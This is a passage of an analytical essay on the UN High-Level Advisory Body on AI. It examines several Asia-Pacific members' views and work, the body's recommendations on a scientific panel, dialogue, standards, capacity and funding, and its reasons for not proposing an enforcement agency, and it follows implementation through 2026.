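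Ema's views on the UN process are harder to find. The University of Tokyo's *Associate Professor EMA Arisa elected to the United Nations’ High-Level Advisory Body* does not quote her, and her published work about other forums is only indirect evidence of her views on this one.

### Kitano: convergence and the steam engine

At Davos in January 2024, a reporter suggested that the growing number of AI initiatives was itself a form of fragmentation. Kitano disagreed. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he belonged to several of the forums, including the OECD's and the Hiroshima process, and that his "gut sense" was that they were largely converging. He also called the UN body "a most diverse group of people", in contrast to the many AI conferences he had attended.

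There was good evidence for convergence among rich democracies. In a 2024 paper, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Socol de la Osa and a co-author found that the G7 countries' national frameworks were highly interoperable with the Hiroshima code of conduct. But it is easy for national frameworks to be compatible with a broad voluntary code, and the G7 is a small group of allies.

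Outside it, support for shared statements was already less consistent. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the Bletchley summit in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. Then in 2025 governments began to treat AI much more as a matter of national security and economic competition, according to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 made "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative and called for looser regulation. By then the EU had chosen binding law, and Japan had passed an act largely meant to promote AI.

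Kitano's claim therefore holds up fairly well for principles but badly for rules. He was talking about discussions in forums, not legislation, so the later divergence does not exactly refute him. But he explained that he knew this because several members sat on many of the same bodies, which is a reason for caution. Forums that share experts will tend to agree, whatever their governments later do.

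Kitano's technical forecast has held up better. Drawing on 40 years in the field, he compared the AI of early 2024 to the steam engine, with the internal combustion engine "yet to come". He described a series of jumps in capability, from deep learning around 2012 to the transformer and diffusion models behind current chatbots and image generators, and predicted several more in the coming years. AI systems have become far more capable since. If he is right that the technology is still young, detailed rules written for one generation of systems will keep going out of date, so institutions that can revise their advice every year will be better suited to it.

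He is also trying to bring about some of these breakthroughs. At OIST, a research institute in Okinawa where he is an adjunct professor, he has pursued "AI scientists", systems meant to make discoveries largely on their own. Another of his projects there automates the analysis of gut bacteria and genomes with AI and robots. He has also served on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risks that the British government commissioned after Bletchley. The advisory body later wanted its own scientific panel to build on that review.

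In OIST's announcement, Kitano says he has been appointed co-chair of one of the advisory body's working groups, though he does not name the group. There is generally little evidence about the other members' roles, but even Kitano's appointment does not connect him with any passage in the final report.

### Ruimin He: Singapore's preference for testing

Singapore, whose national AI strategy Ruimin He led, has a lot at stake in how other countries regulate AI. It came third, behind the United States and China, in the 2023 index that the UN AI Advisory Body used to list the top 60 countries in AI. But its market is far too small for it to impose its own rules on foreign developers.

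Singapore's government has mostly relied on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. The best known is AI Verify, which the country's media and technology regulator introduced in 2022. A company uses it to document its own procedures and run technical tests on a system, such as checks for robustness or for differences in how it treats groups of people, and receives a report rather than a licence. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk" that matched AI Verify with the American government's voluntary risk management framework. A company using one can see which parts of the other it has already covered, so the two frameworks are reasonably compatible.

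Tests suit cross-border work because the same measurement can be useful under several laws. The members cited the same Singaporean regulator as an example of one that had set up sandboxes for supervised trials. But companies with the worst systems can decline a voluntary test, and a test finds only the faults someone thought to look for. Singapore's approach works best where customers or foreign regulators demand the results.

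All of this is government policy. Ruimin He probably supported it, given his job, but his personal views on cross-border rules and any arguments he made for them inside the advisory body are unconfirmed.

### Four recommendations for working together

The scientific panel in Recommendation 1 would have 30 to 50 members serving in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. It would mainly gather existing research rather than do its own, and tell governments where scientists agreed and where they needed to know more. As well as the annual survey, the advisory body's members wanted quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. They took the UN's climate science panel as a precedent but warned against copying it directly.

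The policy dialogue in Recommendation 2 would discuss the panel's findings. It would meet twice a year, and could focus one meeting on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would compare their rules, with companies and civil society taking part, and could choose to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The members did not expect the dialogue to produce worldwide rules on every aspect of AI, which they called "impossible and undesirable".

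Recommendation 3, the standards exchange, addressed a more technical problem. The main international bodies still had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", although the number of AI standards they had produced rose from three in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. Ema found similar confusion over terms in the Hiroshima reports a year later. The exchange would not write its own standards, but a shared register seems useful because two countries can compare test results only if they have measured the same thing.

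The AI office in Recommendation 7 would be small and would borrow some staff from other UN agencies. One of its first priorities would be to help governments compare their risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises a workshop on possible new institutions that the advisory body co-hosted in February 2024. The body eventually decided that the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce had not yet been made. It also found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

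They were especially doubtful about the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, hard to hide, and need particular materials that states largely control. AI is a broad set of technologies, much of it in private hands, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, so inspectors would have much less to count.

The members did name some developments that could justify thinking again:

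- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence"

They added that superintelligence was "not present in today's AI systems". This judgement was about the systems of September 2024 and is poor evidence about those of December 2026.

A more serious problem is that the members did not say who would decide whether a threshold had been crossed, such as a system becoming uncontrollable, or what evidence would be enough. They left governments to decide whether to start negotiations. They recognised that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, so they wanted the scientific panel to watch for such developments and the dialogue to collect incident reports. But those reports would be voluntary, and states and companies have obvious reasons to keep embarrassing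 incidents quiet.

Their caution was still reasonable in 2024. An agency that the leading AI powers refused to join would have learned even less than a voluntary forum. A fixed date for reviewing the thresholds would have improved the proposal with almost no downside.

### The May 2024 survey

While the members worked on the final report, the office of the UN technology envoy surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about AI risks. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The average rating was 3.98, and 71% were concerned or very concerned.

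Respondents from the Asia-Pacific group averaged 3.79, a little below the 3.93 of the Western European and Others group. African respondents were the most worried, at 4.26. The 0.14 gap between the first two groups is too small to be much evidence for Manyika's account of optimism among members from the global South. Only 63 respondents were from the Asia-Pacific group, and by a rough calculation the gap is slightly smaller than its standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it. The envoy's office also recruited respondents through its own and the members' networks, not at random.

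On particular harms, however, the non-Western respondents as a whole were more worried than the Western ones in 12 of 14 areas, with especially large gaps on inaccurate information from AI in critical fields and on unintended actions by autonomous systems. These results do not measure the views of the eight members, one of whom, Balicer, is from Israel, which is in the Western group.

### What has happened since

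The panel and the dialogue have progressed furthest. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. Rahimi-Midani complained in *Global Goals, Local Realities* (2025) that the compact gave no concrete guidance to support them.

On 4 February 2026 Guterres proposed 40 experts for the panel, as reported in Jiji Press' *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI*. The General Assembly then appointed one of them, Yutaka Matsuo, to a three-year term, according to his research group, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory (2026). Both the number of experts and the term length fall within the ranges the advisory body had suggested. The attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) shows that Matsuo chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council while Ema, a member of the advisory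 body, sat on it.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to UNU-CPR's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The programme included a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The format allowed members of the scientific panel to introduce such sessions, much as the advisory body had wanted the two institutions to work together. It is unconfirmed whether any of the eight spoke in Geneva or took part in the panel's work.

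The other two recommendations have taken effect less fully. The international standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025 and held a summit in Seoul that December, which covers some of what the members wanted from the standards exchange. The UN has no separate AI office, but it has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which succeeded the technology envoy's office. This office can do much of the coordinating the members wanted, although AI is only one of its subjects. In *The global conversation on AI governance*, Plantera interviewed the office's AI policy lead, Lucia Velasco, about aligning countries' rules amid geopolitical tension.

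## Rights, inclusion and capacity: Nighat Dad and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim

The first guiding principle in the advisory body's interim report was that AI "should be governed inclusively". That could mean including every country in the talks, protecting people's rights wherever they live, or giving them the means to build and use AI. These do not always go together. A government can attend every summit and still use AI to monitor its critics, and a person with strong legal rights may find that no AI tool works in her language. Dad has mostly worked on rights, while Al-Abdulkarim has worked on rules for AI and on how AI systems can justify their decisions.

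### A seat in the talks

When the UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries were party to none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, it treated a country as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document or, for the Council of Europe's convention, had joined the drafting. The same count for the eight members' countries looks like this:

| Country | OECD principles | G20 principles | Council of Europe drafting | GPAI declaration | G7 statement | Bletchley | Seoul | Total |
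|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Israel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| India | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Pakistan | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

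The G7, G20 and GPAI columns follow from membership, in GPAI's case because GPAI (2022) issued its declaration in the name of all its members. OECD (2024) lists eight non-members that had adopted its principles by December 2023, and only Singapore is in the table. Israel and Japan helped negotiate the convention, according to the Council of Europe. Pakistan is the only one of the seven countries missing from Computer Weekly's list of Bletchley signatories and from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

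Japan's perfect score means less than it seems to, because only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement and therefore score seven. Pakistan's zero is more informative. The country ranked among the top 60 in the AI index that the members used, so a lack of AI activity doesn't fully explain its absence. The other five Asia-Pacific countries in the table make up half of the ten in their group that were party to at least one initiative. Unlike most of her colleagues from the region, Dad therefore came from a country that had no part in the existing talks.

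The count somewhat overstates the exclusion because it leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which were open to Pakistan as a UN member. It also treats every signature alike, whether a government wrote the text or only signed it. Still, absence seems to affect what gets discussed. The members noted that the main initiatives had paid little attention to some priorities of under-represented regions, such as access to computing power and discrimination against marginalised groups.

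Saudi Arabia later joined the OECD recommendation, in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). It joined GPAI in February 2026.

### Dad: abuse by strangers and by the state

Nighat Dad is a lawyer who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in 2012. The foundation runs a helpline for people in Pakistan who face harassment online, many of them women, and offers legal advice, counselling and help with digital security. Callers often need someone with the power to take material down, but that power threatens journalists and activists when the government holds it.

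Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 made it a crime to put a person's face onto a sexually explicit image, which covers many deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos, now usually made with AI). It also allowed the telecommunications regulator to block online content on broad grounds, including public order and morality. Dad's foundation campaigned against the bill because of the powers it gave the state over speech and privacy.

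Dad has also served since 2020 on the Oversight Board, whose outside experts review Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024, as the advisory body was finishing its report, the Board ruled on two AI-generated nude images resembling women in public life, one American and one Indian. Meta had already added the image of the American woman to a database it uses to remove copies automatically. When a user reported the image of the Indian woman, the report closed automatically because nobody at Meta reviewed it within 48 hours, and the user's appeal closed the same way.

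Meta said it had relied on press coverage when it added the American woman's image to the database. The Board objected that many victims of such images are not in the public eye, and overturned the original decision to leave the Indian woman's image up. Meta's rules had banned both images, but the two women received very different protection in practice. The case is only weak evidence of Dad's own views, because the Board doesn't name the members who decide each case. The positions she argued for inside the advisory body are unconfirmed.

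Her foundation's two main concerns were common among the experts whom the UN technology envoy's office surveyed in May 2024. About 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, including impersonation, and 65% about governments using AI in ways that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance. Fewer than half felt the same about AI systems acting in unintended ways.

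### Al-Abdulkarim: reasons a person can check

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim received a doctorate in computer science, specialising in AI and law, from the University of Liverpool in 2017, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*. With Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon at Liverpool, she developed ANGELIC, a method for turning a body of case law into a computer program.

Suppose a company claims that a rival stole its trade secret. The program breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether the information was really secret and whether the rival got it by improper means. It keeps dividing these questions until it reaches facts about the case, such as whether the company made its staff sign confidentiality agreements. Each question has a written rule for combining the answers below it, so a lawyer can trace the result back to the facts. Neural networks, which most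 current AI systems use, have no such rules to read, so their decisions are much harder to explain.

Al-Abdulkarim returned to the subject in December 2024, when she moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3* (2024), she describes transparency as needed "throughout the whole AI life cycle" and explainability as "reasoning and justifying the outcome". If a bank's AI refuses a man a loan, transparency would let him see how the bank built and tested the system, and explainability would let him see why it refused him. She wanted studies to find suitable measures of both for each use of AI. She also warned against overly detailed explanations, apparently because users might then trust a system more than they should.

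That worry is fair, since a long explanation can be convincing without being accurate. But neither transparency nor explainability gives the man anyone to appeal to, so he also needs a law and a regulator or court to apply it.

Al-Abdulkarim also leads the drafting and review of regulations on data and emerging technologies in the Shura Council, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's profile *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, which names no particular regulation. The king appoints the council's members, and the council only advises on legislation, so even a leading position gives her limited power over the final law.

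She had earlier joined the expert group that helped prepare UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The recommendation treats human rights and dignity as its foundation and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments revised the experts' draft before they adopted it in November 2021, so it is hard to attribute any particular clause to her.

UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), the record of a press briefing that August about the coming report, lists Al-Abdulkarim as a speaker. However, the moderator introduced only Carme Artigas and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member from Senegal, and the transcript attributes no remarks to Al-Abdulkarim.

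### The means to use AI: Recommendations 4 and 5

In Riyadh, Al-Abdulkarim discussed language more directly than any other part of capacity. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni of Morocco had just explained that some languages lack the building blocks computers need to process them. Al-Abdulkarim replied that including data sets in all languages would be "very crucial". Three months earlier, Riyadh Daily had reported remarks from New York on Saudi efforts, but they don't show whether she thought richer countries should pay for poorer ones.

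For a team in Pakistan that wants to detect online abuse in Pashto, capacity would mean having examples of abusive posts in the language, people trained to label them and adapt a model, and computing time. The members found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The measure is rough because most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Funding was also very uneven. Foundations, most of them American, gave only 10% of their grants for AI projects serving the UN's development goals to organisations in low- or middle-income countries.

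The capacity development network in Recommendation 4 would link UN-affiliated centres that would share trainers, data and computing power. The Pashto team could use a centre's computers to adapt a model, then test it in a supervised trial. Public officials would learn how to govern AI, and promising individuals could spend time at universities or technology companies. The members thought that every country needed people who understood the strengths and limits of the systems it bought or borrowed, but that not every country needed to build its own models.

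Recommendation 5 was a global fund to provide what countries could not get otherwise. Governments and companies would contribute money, or provide computing time, models and training below market cost. The fund would "put a floor under the AI divide" but would not guarantee access to the most advanced computing. The members roughly estimated its cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. That was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

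The members' own figures give some reason to doubt that companies would pay. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports UN development work in general, had about $57.7 million from donors in 2023, so even the low estimate for the AI fund is six times as much. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of the report. AI companies would have more reason to support an AI fund, since the people it trained could become customers. But for the same reason they would probably prefer to donate access to their own products, which could leave poorer countries dependent on them.

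Governments have done less with these two proposals than with the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. On the fund, the Global Digital Compact only asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that took the members' proposal into account. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has since paid into a global fund for AI, or whether the network exists in the form the members proposed.

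### Human rights without enforcement

The members wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance", and that this applied to all seven recommendations. Of their five guiding principles, the one on human rights and international law received the strongest support in consultations, from governments and companies as well as campaigners.

According to Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), the final report was less ambitious than the interim one. The group, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported the members' work throughout. The interim report had stressed aligning different AI rules with shared norms, while the final report put more emphasis on international cooperation. The group considered this a mistake because harmonising norms around human rights is central to the UN's purpose. It also argued that the UN should be able to monitor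 risks and harmonise standards before making AI easier to obtain.

The criticism about norms seems right, but the proposed order is harder to defend. People in poorer countries already use AI made elsewhere, and abusers already have deepfake tools. If training and computing power had to wait for agreed standards, the local officials and researchers who could respond to these harms would go without both in the meantime.

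The group was also concerned about the proposed AI office, which it expected to be in New York. Campaigners can currently influence digital policy through many UN bodies and forums, and a single, more closed office might shut them out. This could matter a lot to an organisation like Dad's, which cannot easily keep staff in New York, though following a dozen separate forums is also expensive.

Some organisations wanted much more than coordination and asked the members for a new body with "muscle and teeth". But the members also reported feedback that countries would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for enforcing AI rules this way. They proposed no such body, and hoped that peer pressure would partly substitute for enforcement and that civil society and scientists would hold governments and companies to account. Artigas told reporters in Geneva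 that the recommendations were ones "people can decide to adopt or not", but also that the real global deficit was in accountability.

An enforcement body needs a legal duty to enforce. But the members had also counted 23 binding instruments, including the main human rights treaties, that might already apply to AI and would need interpreting. They could have asked existing UN human rights bodies to set out what those treaties require of, for example, police face recognition. They came close when they suggested workshops on how human rights law applies to new uses of AI. A firm request with a deadline would have taken little effort and answered much of the criticism.

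A new treaty was also possible. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature two weeks before the final report came out. Israel was among the first to sign, and Japan signed later. But most of the countries that negotiated it were European, and a UN treaty would need agreement among governments with much less in common.

### Whether both members could mean the same thing

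Dad and Al-Abdulkarim both served on a body that called for "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". Human rights law treats these as three separate duties. A state respects a right by not violating it, for example by not spying on people unlawfully. It protects a right by stopping others from violating it, for example by outlawing deepfake abuse. It fulfils a right by providing what people need to enjoy it, which could include training or AI tools in their own language.

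The two members could probably agree about protection and fulfilment. They seem more likely to differ over respect, where the danger comes from the state. Dad's foundation has openly opposed her own government's powers. Al-Abdulkarim sits in an appointed legislature, and in Riyadh she spoke about Saudi policy as something she shared in. After the head of the Saudi data authority described a programme that awards organisations badges for their performance on AI ethics, she congratulated him on "all these efforts and incentives that we are doing here" and praised Saudi attention to "the cultural aspects" of AI.

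A moderator will usually be polite to a guest, and nothing in these remarks rejects any human right. But a government can pursue ethics and cultural fit without letting anyone challenge it in court, and Dad's work depends on people being able to do that.

Their countries also had different obligations under "international human rights law". Pakistan ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression, in 2010. Saudi Arabia had not joined it when the final report came out. Al-Abdulkarim served in a personal capacity, so she did not necessarily share her government's position.

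Both members could therefore sincerely accept the same sentence and disagree about whether police may scan the faces of people at a protest. The final report did not assign anyone to settle such disagreements, which probably made consensus easier. As a result, the sentence offers a protester very little until a court or a UN body decides what it requires.
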